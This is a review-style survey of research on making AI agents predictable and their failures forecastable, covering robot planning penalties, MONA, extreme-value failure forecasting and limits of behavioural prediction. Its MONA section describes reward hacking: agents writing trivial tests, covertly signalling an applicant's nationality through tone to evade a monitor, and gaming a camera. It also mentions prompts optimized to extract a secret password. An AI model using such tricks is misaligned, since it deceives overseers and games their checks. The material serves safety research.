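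The penalty worked well when robots started at the corners of a square and each had to swap places with the robot opposite. Chiva Gil and colleagues ran this task 50 times for each setting and measured how much each robot revised its plan per step. The average revision fell from 2.12 without the penalty to 0.52 at $\lambda=2.5$ and 0.50 at $\lambda=5$. The robots also accelerated less.

In simulated traffic without the penalty, cars became deadlocked, each waiting for the other, in 30% of runs at a T-junction and 73% of runs where two lanes merged. The penalty eliminated these deadlocks at both values of $\lambda$, and the cars travelled further. They also revised their plans more, which Chiva Gil and colleagues attribute to forecasts that didn't follow the road closely. Some of the increase may have come from ending the deadlocks, since a car stuck in one has little to revise.

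Predictability raised task performance in these tests because each robot benefited when the others were easier to predict. All the robots used the same forecasting model. A single warehouse operator could arrange that, but cars from different manufacturers would need a common standard.

Chiva Gil and colleagues also placed a single predictable car among recorded human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 30 runs per setting. Each cell gives the results for $\lambda$ = 0, 75 and 120. These $\lambda$ values are larger than before because the planner's other costs are on a different scale.

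| Scene | Collisions (% of runs) | Distance covered (m) | Gap from the human driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing 1 | 43 / 0 / 0 | 74.5 / 68.4 / 55.8 | 4.1 / 3.4 / 2.6 |
| Crossing 2 | 87 / 0 / 23 | 75.8 / 55.4 / 37.5 | 12.7 / 4.6 / 2.9 |
| Intersection | 27 / 0 / 0 | 69.7 / 72.7 / 71.9 | 24.8 / 24.6 / 19.9 |
| Emergency | 53 / 0 / 0 | 61.4 / 68.9 / 60.1 | 8.6 / 2.0 / 1.5 |

At $\lambda=75$ there were no collisions, but the car covered less ground in the two crossings. At $\lambda=120$ it covered even less, and collisions occurred again in one crossing.

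The other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so none of the improvement came from their predicting the car better. Chiva Gil and colleagues think that a car that drives like a human keeps the model's forecasts of the other cars accurate, because humans produced the training data. The recordings also favour such a car, because the other drivers had steered around a human, and a car that stays near that human's path is less likely to hit them. The baseline planner was weak too, colliding in up to 87% of runs.

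### An observer who is wrong about the goal

In another simulation by Chiva Gil and colleagues, a robot was heading for goal B. The modelled observer began with a 70% belief that it was heading for goal A and updated this belief by Bayes' rule as the robot moved.

With a moderate $\lambda$, the robot started out closer to the path she expected, then turned towards B and gradually corrected her belief. With $\lambda$ at 20 or 40, it never reached B, because each step towards A made her more confident in A, which lowered the reward for the next step towards B. Suppose a robot bound for A is twice as likely to take each of these steps as one bound for B. Her belief in A then rises from 70% to 82% after one step and to 90% after two.

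The observer's forecasts improve along the way, so a measure that tracks only predictability would count this failure as a success. A legible robot would instead show its real goal early.

If the penalty is too small, the robot may still behave unpredictably. Chiva Gil and colleagues recommend finding $\lambda$ by experiment for each planner and forecasting model. They also suggest changing $\lambda$ during a run or setting a minimum level of task performance. Lepers and colleagues suggest limiting how much task reward the agent may give up, which would stop a robot from abandoning its goal to do what a mistaken observer expects.

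### Actions that reveal where the agent is

An observer may want to know an agent's present state instead of its next action. In *Training Observable Control Policies to Expose Agent State Through Actions*, Enriquez Fernandez and Bird (2026) trained a simulated aircraft to stay near a target on the ground. A separate program, the estimator, had a model of how the aircraft flies and a copy of the aircraft's policy. During flight it received only the steering commands, which set how steeply the aircraft banked, and had to work out the aircraft's position and velocity relative to the target.

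The natural way to stay near the target is to circle it, and this tells the estimator very little. The bank angle is the same at every point of the circle, so the commands don't show which point the aircraft has reached. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird therefore ran the estimator during training and paid the agent for its accuracy:

$$r = \left[\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{R_0^2}\right) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e\rVert^2}{R_1^2}\right)\right]\Delta t.$$

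Here $d$ is the distance to the target, $e$ is the error in the estimated position and velocity, and $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. $R_0$ and $R_1$ set how quickly each payment shrinks. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the distance term alone, over 14,500 simulated flights:

| Measure at the end of the flight | Trained for the task only | Trained for the estimator too |
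|---|---|---|
| Mean position error, all flights | 274 m | 12.2 m |
| Mean position error, without the task-only flights where the estimator lost track | 21.8 m | 12.2 m |
| Median position error, without those flights | 3.85 m | 1.29 m |
| Task reward at the 80th percentile | 80.1 | 79.1 |

The estimator lost track of the task-only aircraft in 32% of flights, which explains the huge average in the first row. The improvement reduced the task reward by about 1%, but training took nearly five times as many simulated steps. In a typical flight, the aircraft still flew a rough circle, with its centre slightly to one side of the target. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird conclude that many policies do the task about equally well, and that the extra reward selects one whose actions are more informative.

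Revealing actions are not the same as predictable ones. Someone who only wants to forecast the next bank angle would do best with the perfect circle, where it never changes. The information that an action $A$ gives about the state $S$ is

$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A\mid S) \le H(A),$$

so an action that the observer could predict with certainty tells her nothing new. The trained aircraft is easier to locate because its commands vary with its position. Once the observer has located it, she can use the policy to forecast what it will do next, but the study didn't test such forecasts. Nor did it test people, who would have neither a copy of the policy nor the estimator's arithmetic.

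### What it costs to reveal a goal

Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give an agent a model of the observer with the same structure as the agent's own decision model. They report results from their 2022 work on legibility, or how quickly an observer can infer the agent's goal. The agent normally prefers the action with the highest value $Q(s,a)$, and they changed this value to

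$$Q_{\text{leg}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \alpha\log P_{\text{obs}}(\pi\mid a,s),$$

where $P_{\text{obs}}(\pi\mid a,s)$ is the probability that the modelled observer gives to the agent's true policy $\pi$ after seeing the action. A larger $\alpha$ favours actions that other policies would be unlikely to take.

The agent walked through tunnels with patches of several colours, collecting reward on one colour and avoiding obstacles. The more legible it was, the more it kept off the other colours:

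| $\alpha$ | Legibility score | Reward from its own colour | Tunnels completed without hitting an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 95% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 87% |

Raising $\alpha$ to 1 produced most of the gain in legibility and reduced the reward by 5%. Raising it further barely changed either, but the share of tunnels in which the agent hit an obstacle rose from 5% to 13%. The observer in this test was again a program.

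### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

The methods so far reward an agent for matching a forecast of its behaviour. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, instead uses an overseer's forecast of what an action will lead to. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several actions together earn undeserved reward that none of them would earn alone. The overseer might not recognize such a strategy even while looking at it.

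Because ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the whole return, an action that earns nothing itself can score well by setting up a later payoff, whether or not anyone understands how. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgement in their place. The agent chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^{I}(s_t,a_t) + r^{A}(s_t,a_t).$$

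Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer expects to be useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three environments. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods gave the agent the same rewards at each step. They differed only in whether rewards from the second step could influence what the agent learned about the first.

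In the programming task, the agent wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, even if they covered little of the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write very simple tests and poor code that passed them. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

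In the loan task, the agent rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained agent learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of the rewritten text, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, this agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent's score didn't change, and was about the highest possible without using nationality.

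The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which the agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so an agent gets more reward if it parks one block in front of the camera and then pushes both in. MONA agents didn't learn this trick, while agents that optimized over more steps did.

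The researchers also varied the overseer's foresight in this game by adding random errors to the approval. With poorer foresight, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task at all. Even with large errors, the agent performed well without the trick at some intermediate number of steps. But before the errors were added, the approval was calculated perfectly from a well-behaved policy, which a real overseer wouldn't have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) replaces this calculation with approval that a program learns. It confirms that MONA avoids the trick that ordinary training teaches, but the agents trained this way did the task less well than those with perfect approval.

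Approval must be based on the outcome the overseer expects rather than the actual outcome. In a further loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and based approval on a score of its decision. The agent soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to that copy through the tone of the summary, and reward hacking returned.

Farquhar and colleagues say that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less measured reward than ordinary training. Some of the lost reward is undeserved, as in the programming task, but some comes from good strategies that people would not have foreseen. Their example is a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have had no reason to approve it. They therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, where they judged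 the danger from unforeseen strategies to be limited. They intend it for much more capable systems.

MONA also does not prevent some kinds of cheating. An agent can still earn undeserved reward with a single action, for instance by writing code that checks for each expected test and returns the stored answer. It may also pursue a multi-step trick that it learned elsewhere, since MONA only stops this stage of training from encouraging it.

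In a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the result as agents whose long-term plans follow strategies that humans can predict. The experiments measured reward and cheating, but not how well people could forecast the agents' actions. An overseer who approves equally of two corridors gives the robot no reason to prefer either, so its choice between them can still be random. She may be able to rule out strategies she would never have approved, such as blocking the camera, but this forecasts broad kinds of action rather than exact ones. Farquhar and colleagues also allow a committee or a prediction market to supply the approval, in which case there may be no single person who can make even that forecast.

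## Training agents whose failures and test results can be forecast

A hospital deciding whether to buy a delivery robot may care less about the robot's next turn than about how often it will fail over a year. The hospital would then want to forecast a figure that summarizes many runs, such as a failure rate or an average return. Researchers have trained agents so that a small test gives better estimates of both.

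### Extrapolating from near misses

A test of 1,000 situations may produce no failures even though the agent will fail several times in the 100,000 situations it meets once in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of such a test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability $p$ that the model fails in each test situation.
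2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity. In a test of 1,000 situations, the highest score counts as roughly one in 1,000 and the tenth highest as one in 100.
4. Extend the line to the rarity that matters in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. Under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of distributions approach one of three shapes, and the line is approximately straight for one of these, the Gumbel.

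Suppose the hospital tests its robot in 1,000 situations. The tenth-highest failure probability is 0.01%, the highest is 0.1%, and the scores between them lie on the line. On this line, $-\ln p$ shrinks by a quarter each time the situation becomes ten times rarer:

| Rarity of the situation | $-\ln p$ | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (tested) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 (tested) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
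| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |

The hospital can also start from a failure probability and use the line to find how often situations exceed it. For example, about one situation in 6.6 million has a failure probability above 10%. Among 100,000 situations, the highest failure probability exceeds 2.1% about 63% of the time, so 2.1% is not an upper limit.

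Small probabilities can also add up. If the robot meets 10,000 situations, each with a 0.01% chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too.

Measuring a failure probability of 0.01% by repetition takes tens of thousands of runs. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided these runs by calculating the probability of a particular harmful output directly from the language model. This calculation is harder for an agent that takes many steps.

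Researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Most of the queries asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

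In another experiment, which came closer to agents' behaviour, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of developer instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 in cases where no instructions in the test had made the model prefer the misaligned answer, which is where a forecast matters most. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do in a more open-ended task.

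### When the test misses a kind of failure

The extrapolation assumes that the riskiest test situations resemble the riskiest ones in deployment. Suppose a fire alarm rings in one situation in 5,000, and the robot then blocks an exit half the time. A test of 1,000 situations has an 82% chance of including no alarm. The line still gives a failure probability of 2.1% for a one-in-100,000 situation, but in 100,000 situations the robot will meet about 20 alarms and block an exit about 10 times. This can happen even when the test and deployment situations come from the same distribution, as they do here. Jones and colleagues did not study distribution shift, which could make the forecast worse.

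Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, break the error of the forecast into parts:

$$\text{forecast} - \text{actual worst score} = T + C - G + \text{remainder}.$$

- $T$, the *rank term*, is present even when the line describes the distribution exactly, because the ten test scores are a random sample. On average it is positive for almost any practical test size, so it makes the forecast too pessimistic. With 44 test situations and 891 in deployment, and scores that follow an exponential distribution, the average forecast equals the worst score to expect from about 2.7 times as many deployment situations.
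- $C$, the *curvature term*, appears when the true scores bend away from the line. If they level off in rarer situations, the forecast is too high, and if they climb faster, it is too low.
- $G$, the *occupancy term*, appears when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of situation that the test lacks, such as the fire alarm. It makes the forecast too low.

The remainder covers other departures from the line. The positive rank term is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that their forecasts were too low only about a third of the time. But a missed kind of failure can outweigh the rank term, leading the hospital to overestimate its robot's safety.

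Training can change the scale of the rank term but little else about it. The other terms depend on the agent's behavior, so Schwarzer and Niekum train the agent to reduce them.

### Fine-tuning for forecastable failures

At each training step, their software randomly splits a set of situations into a small test part and a large deployment part. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test part and compares the line with the highest scores in the deployment part. It then adjusts the agent to reduce the *forecastability loss*,

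$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_j w_j\,\big(\hat Q_j - Y_j\big)^2,$$

where $Y_j$ is the $j$-th highest deployment score, $\hat Q_j$ is the line's forecast of it, and the weights $w_j$ make each tenfold range of deployment sizes count equally. A new split at every step matters because, with a fixed one, the model learned to raise its scores on the particular situations in the test part, which did not help with new situations.

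An agent can also become easier to forecast by failing more. Schwarzer and Niekum found that training with the loss alone often had this effect, so they block any part of an update that would raise a risk score. If the forecast for a dangerous situation is too low, the only direct way left to reduce the error is to make the agent safer in that situation. Another term in the objective preserves the agent's performance on its main task.

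### The gridworld experiment

The agent moves on an 8×8 grid and has ten steps to reach a goal worth 1 point. It loses 0.01 points per step and 1 point per trap. About 1.5 layouts in 1,000 are full of traps, and the rest have none. A test set of 96 layouts contains an average of 0.15 trap layouts, and a deployment set of 1,920 contains about 3. So about 86% of test sets contain none, while about 95% of deployment sets contain at least one.

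The risk score is the agent's *regret*, the amount by which its expected return falls short of the best possible. Schwarzer and Niekum calculated it exactly, which avoids the noise a designer would face when estimating it from repeated runs.

They first trained a policy for return, then fine-tuned copies of it either for forecastability or for lower average regret, which amounts to more return. Both objectives also rewarded mean return on the original training tasks. The results are averages over 30 training runs for forecastability and 10 for return, compared with the policy before fine-tuning:

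| Measure | Fine-tuned for return | Fine-tuned for forecastability |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return on the original training tasks | up 18% | up 27% |
| Worst regret on new layouts | divided by 2.6 | divided by 3.5 |
| Squared error in forecasting the worst regret | divided by 15 | divided by 14 |
| The same, after correcting the forecasts | divided by 26 | divided by 52 |

Without the correction, training for forecastability improved the forecasts no more than training for return did. Much of the improvement may come from failures becoming smaller. If training divided every regret by 3.5, the line and the true scores would both shrink by that factor, and the squared error would fall by a factor of about 12.

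The correction multiplies each forecast by one number and adds another, both fitted on the training layouts. It reduced the squared error for the original policy by a factor of 6. For the fine-tuned agents, it reduced the remaining error by a further factor of about 3.7 after training for forecastability and 1.7 after training for return. This suggests that the remaining errors were more consistent across sets of layouts for the agents trained for forecastability than for those trained for return.

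The original policy had only 500 training steps and clearly had more to learn, since training for return improved it too. The rise in return therefore does not show that forecastable failures improve performance in general, and making a fully trained agent forecastable might still reduce its return.

### The password game

Schwarzer and Niekum also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Its instructions contained a secret word that it must never reveal, and the prompts were attempts to extract the word. The risk score depended on the probability that the model's next word was the secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained text that an algorithm had optimized to extract the word, so a test set of 44 prompts usually included none of them.

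Training for forecastability reduced the squared error of forecasts by a factor of about 60 on passwords absent from training, averaged over ten training runs. It also lowered the highest probability of a leak on those passwords by about 40 orders of magnitude. Training the model directly not to leak the password lowered that probability about as much but damaged the model more. Models trained for forecastability answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, while directly trained models answered 0 to 9 normally. An earlier version of the paper reported a 16-fold improvement in forecasts for the directly trained models, but the researchers had mistakenly used a different formula, so that figure isn't comparable with the 60-fold reduction.

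Lowering the highest scores can also squeeze them together, which reduces the forecast error even if they fit a straight line no better. In the expanded version of their paper, Schwarzer and Niekum measured this on a harder set of password prompts and on real user prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. On WildChat, a failure was a reply that began with a word from a list of obscenities. They calculated an adjusted gain by rescaling the trained model's scores to about the spread of a straightened version of the original ones. They also tried a gentler form of training, which let lowered scores rise back towards their original values and penalized changes in spread. In the table, a factor below 1 means that the forecasts got worse:

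| Prompts | Training | Factor by which squared error fell | The same, adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Original method | 185 | 0.20 |
| Password | Gentler method | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| WildChat | Original method | 6.4 | 0.18 |
| WildChat | Gentler method | 3.2 | 3.2 |

By the adjusted measure, the original method's whole gain came from compression. Schwarzer and Niekum consider such a gain valid because the forecasts are closer, and use the adjusted figure only as a diagnostic. The gentler method made the scores fit the line better and changed the model much less, but it reduced risk much less. On the password prompts, it typically cut the highest probability of a leak by a factor of about 400.

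### Training for accurate estimates of return

Schwarzer and Niekum took the idea of training a model to be easier to evaluate from *evaluation-aware reinforcement learning* (EvA-RL), which concerns an agent's average return instead of its worst failures. A second network, the evaluator, sees the returns from a few short test runs and estimates the agent's *value* in other states, meaning the return to expect from there. The agent maximizes

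$$J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\big(V^\pi(s)-\hat V(s)\big)^2\right],$$

where $J$ is its expected return, $V^\pi(s)$ is its true value in state $s$, $\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's estimate, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

If the evaluator never changes, raising $\beta$ can never raise the return of the best policy. Let policies 1 and 2 be the best at weights $\beta_1<\beta_2$, with returns $J_1, J_2$ and errors $E_1, E_2$. Then

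$$J_1-\beta_1E_1 \ge J_2-\beta_1E_2, \qquad J_2-\beta_2E_2 \ge J_1-\beta_2E_1.$$

Adding these inequalities gives $(\beta_2-\beta_1)(E_1-E_2)\ge 0$, so $E_2\le E_1$. The left inequality then gives $J_2\le J_1$. The argument holds for any fixed penalty of this form, including the $R-kU$ objective that Jarne Ornia and colleagues use.

Experiments in simplified versions of three Atari games, with 20 training runs per setting, agreed with the proof. With a fixed evaluator, larger weights reduced both the error and the return. When the evaluator kept learning alongside the agent, the error stayed low and the return stayed close to that of ordinary training. The evaluator could adapt to the agent, so the agent did not have to give up good behaviour that the evaluator could not yet assess.

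The researchers also trained simulated robots, again 20 times each. The table compares EvA-RL with ordinary training followed by the most accurate of three standard methods for estimating value from recorded runs. Errors are average absolute errors, with standard errors after the ± sign:

| Measure | HalfCheetah | Reacher (a robot arm) | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, ordinary training | 5.28 ± 0.66 | 35.30 ± 2.87 | 15.80 ± 5.74 |
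| Error, EvA-RL | 4.18 ± 0.49 | 13.90 ± 0.26 | 16.47 ± 6.61 |
| Return of EvA-RL relative to ordinary training | 105.2% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

EvA-RL lost almost no return, but accuracy clearly improved only on Reacher. On HalfCheetah, error fell by 1.10, about 1.3 times the standard error of that difference, so the improvement may be due to chance. On Ant, error rose slightly, by much less than its standard error.

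In a navigation task, EvA-RL reduced the evaluation error mostly through a better evaluator, and the agents themselves became only slightly easier to assess, if at all. The agent had to cross a square with obstacles, but its short test runs took place in an open field where each step was twice as long. Over 30 training runs, the best standard method had an average error of 2.11 for agents with ordinary training and 1.97 for agents trained with EvA-RL. EvA-RL's own evaluator reduced the error to 1.65. The average return was −4.78 with EvA-RL and −4.61 with ordinary training, a difference well within the standard errors.

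### Individual actions

No forecaster predicted an agent's next action in these experiments. In the password game, the failure is a single action, and training made it so rare that a forecast of "no leak" would almost always be right. But that forecast would be little help in predicting which other word the model will choose.

A hospital that expects ten failures in 100,000 deliveries can decide whether to use the robot and how many staff to keep on call, but it can't tell which delivery to stop. An agent's route can also be unpredictable even when its regret is small and forecastable. In a gridworld layout without traps, a goal three squares across and two down has ten shortest routes. An agent that picks one of them at random has zero regret, but an observer has 3.32 bits of uncertainty about its route. An agent that always takes the same shortest route has the same regret and the same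 value, so neither the forecastability loss nor the EvA-RL penalty favors the more predictable agent.

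## Whether the gains carry over to other environments and other forecasters

Suppose a company trains a hospital robot with a predictability penalty, and its own forecasting model then makes half as many errors about the robot's route. A second hospital that is thinking of buying the robot would have three further questions:

- If the company uses the same method to retrain the robot in the new building, will the robot again become more predictable at a similar cost in return?
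- If the company installs the trained robot without retraining it, will the robot stay predictable?
- Will a nurse, or a forecasting model that played no part in the training, also find the robot easier to predict?

Gains in predictability can carry over in one respect but not another. A method might work in every building but produce robots that become erratic when someone moves the furniture. Or a robot might behave steadily everywhere, but in a way that only the company's model has learned to predict.

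### What the training studies tested

The table below compares the main methods for making agents more predictable. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Schwarzer and Niekum, 2025) introduces EvA-RL, which makes an agent's average return easier to estimate. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) reports the results on forecastable failures.

| Study | Environments | Measure of predictability | Effect on return | Separate forecaster? | Changed environment? |
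|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarne Ornia and colleagues | Grids, driving, simulated robots | Entropy rate under the method's own model | From a small gain to a 60% loss | No | No |
| Eysenbach and colleagues | Driving, simulated robots | Bits used per observation | Lower with small budgets | No | Yes, but measured return only |
| Saanum and colleagues | Eight movement tasks | How well actions compress | Kept or raised by LZ-SAC, often lowered by SPAC | No | Sensor noise, return only |
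| Mysore and colleagues | Four simulated tasks, a drone | Smoothness | Up in 7 of 16 cases, down in 9 | No | Real drone, smoothness only |
| Ahn and colleagues | Five simulated tasks, a robot arm | Smoothness | Mostly no clear change | No | Real arm, success and smoothness |
| Lepers and colleagues | Seven mazes | A modelled observer's errors | Paths 2% longer | Yes, 19 people | No |
| Chiva Gil and colleagues | Robots, simulated and recorded traffic | Distance from a shared forecast | Fewer deadlocks, but slower in some scenes | No | No |
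| Enriquez Fernandez and Bird | Simulated aircraft | An estimator's error | 1% lower | No | No |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Simple Atari games, robots, navigation | Error in estimated return | Almost unchanged if the evaluator keeps learning | Yes, standard estimators | Only a change built into training |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Grid, password game, chatbot prompts | Error in forecasts of the worst failures | 27% higher in the grid | Yes, a close variant | Not in the main experiments |

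Only Lepers and colleagues had people predict an agent's next move. Schwarzer and Niekum tried a separate forecaster, but it was very similar to the one they trained with. Their method needs a formula for how rare each risk score is. Models trained with one formula also became easier to forecast with another, but in both cases the forecast extrapolates a straight line from the same scores.

A forecaster that trains alongside the agent may have advantages that an outsider lacks. You and colleagues train the agent's policy together with an encoder that summarizes each situation and a model that predicts the agent's actions from those summaries. The agent can earn more reward by acting in ways that this encoder and model predict well. An outsider who has neither may not find the same actions easier to predict.

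### Where predictability was cheap

Making agents more predictable reduced task reward only slightly where many policies earned nearly the same reward, as in the aircraft task and the mazes. Enriquez Fernandez and Bird also mention earlier experiments in which the agent trained for the estimator did better at the task than the agent trained only for the task.

Gains were also common where the agent could avoid sources of randomness, such as a slippery floor, and where several robots had to coordinate.

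Agents lost a lot of task reward when the behaviour that earned it was hard to predict, as seems to have been the case for the two-legged and four-legged robots trained with PARL, the entropy-rate method. Other penalties, such as the smoothness penalty on an agent that usually stopped after one adjustment, had little effect because they rarely applied.

A penalty weight that works in one environment can be a poor choice in another, even a similar one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues used the same simulator and the same weight, $k=0.5$, in the driving tasks. Total reward was 11% higher than with plain PPO on the highway but 39% lower at the roundabout.

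These patterns are tentative because the environments differ in many ways at once. No published study appears to compare return–predictability frontiers across several environments with the same forecasters and equal tuning. The PARL experiments come close, with five penalty weights on three simulated robots, but the only forecaster was the method's own model.

Even without a predictability penalty, an agent's return in a new environment can be hard to anticipate. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained language-model agents in one environment and tested them in others. Agents trained on an online shop, a household game or a search task also improved elsewhere on average, though by much less than in their training environment. But after training on BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, models with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 3.23 points lower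 in the other environments. In the online shop, their score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. The study measured only task performance, so it doesn't show whether the agents also became harder to predict.

### Why past behaviour may not predict future behaviour

An observer who has watched an agent for years may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment, even if it never acts at random. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much the observer can know.

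Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent acts as if it had an internal model of cause and effect and chose the best decision according to that model. They use the model only to represent the agent's choices, and do not claim that the agent computes them this way. The internal model is a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for calculating each one from other variables and hidden random factors. To predict the effect of forcing a variable to take a certain value, one replaces that variable's rule with the value and leaves the other rules unchanged.

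They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning its internal model gives the right probabilities for the results of every decision in the training environment. The observer knows these probabilities too, from records in which the agent tried every decision at least occasionally. She cannot see the internal model, so she has to consider every model that fits the records.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Each patient belongs to one of five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The patient's blood pressure, coded as 0 or 1, also affects the result. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1.

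The table shows two internal models that the AI might have. Each cell in the last three columns gives the result of treatment 0, then of treatment 1:

| Patient type | Blood pressure in training | Recovers in training, both models | Recovers with the second drug, model A | Recovers with the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
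| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share who recover | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

Both models fit the training records perfectly, and an AI with either one prefers treatment 1. With the second drug, an AI with model A still prefers treatment 1, but an AI with model B switches to treatment 0. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure was 0 in training, so the records don't show how these patients respond when their blood pressure is 1.

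### What an observer can still rule out

Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a changed environment if, whichever internal model it has, the observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent.

To rule out a decision $d^*$, she needs another decision $d$ that is better even in the least favourable case. Suppose the change forces a variable to take the value $z$, and the result $Y$ lies between 0 and 1. She knows the results for cases that already had the value $z$ in training. In all other cases, $d$ might give 0 and $d^*$ might give 1. If the agent has no other information about each case, she can therefore rule out $d^*$ exactly when some $d$ satisfies

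$$P_d(z)\,\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z] \;>\; P_{d^*}(z)\,\mathbb{E}_{d^*}[Y\mid z] + 1 - P_{d^*}(z).$$

Here $P_d(z)$ is how often $z$ occurred in training under decision $d$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y\mid z]$ is the average result in those cases.

In the medical example, 40% of training patients had a blood pressure of 1. All of them recovered with treatment 1, and half recovered with treatment 0. The observer can't rule out treatment 0, because the value for treatment 1 is 0.4 and the value for treatment 0 is $0.2+0.6=0.8$. An AI that fits the records might therefore expect treatment 1 to do 40 percentage points worse than treatment 0. With the same recovery rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two thirds of the training patients had a blood pressure of 1.

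Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens when the observer knows less about the AI or about the change. The table gives lower bounds on how much better the AI might think one treatment is than the other. She can rule out the worse treatment only if one of the bounds is above zero:

| What the observer knows | Treatment 1 minus treatment 0 | Treatment 0 minus treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug sets blood pressure to 1 | −0.40 | −0.80 |
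| The same, but the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same, but the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with at least 90% of the recorded recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of the new patients have a blood pressure of 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure will change | −1 | −1 |

The last row holds for any records. If the agent learns that a variable will behave differently but not how, its past behaviour gives the observer no information about what it will choose. She can rule out more of the agent's possible choices if she has seen it in several environments, or if she knows that certain hidden factors do not affect both the blood pressure and the result.

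These are worst-case limits, and an observer can often do better. The calculation treats far-fetched internal models the same as plausible ones, but a forecaster could consider some more likely than others. The limits also apply only to observers who rely on records of behaviour. Someone with a copy of the AI and a good simulation of the new patients can run the copy and see which treatment it picks.

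Real agents may not have a consistent internal model. An agent that has just learned the habit of giving treatment 1 would keep giving it, and would be easy to predict. Bellot and colleagues extend their results to agents that only roughly maximize what they value, but their theory would not cover an agent without a stable goal.

### What this means for gains measured in training

A predictability penalty applied only in the training environment cannot distinguish between the two medical AIs. Once each has finished exploring, it gives every patient treatment 1, so both get a perfect score.

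Suppose a forecaster learns from the records and gives treatment 1 a probability of 99%. Her log loss is 0.014 bits per patient during training. If the AI has model B, it gives every patient treatment 0 once they take the second drug, and her loss rises to 6.64 bits per patient. The AI is still deterministic, so its entropy is zero before and after the change for anyone who knows its policy.

Training for predictability could make this problem worse. If an agent keeps to a narrow range of movements, as the penalized Walker and Ant did, an observer sees it in fewer situations. Her records may then be less useful for predicting what it will do if someone pushes it into an unfamiliar situation. No study in the table tested this.

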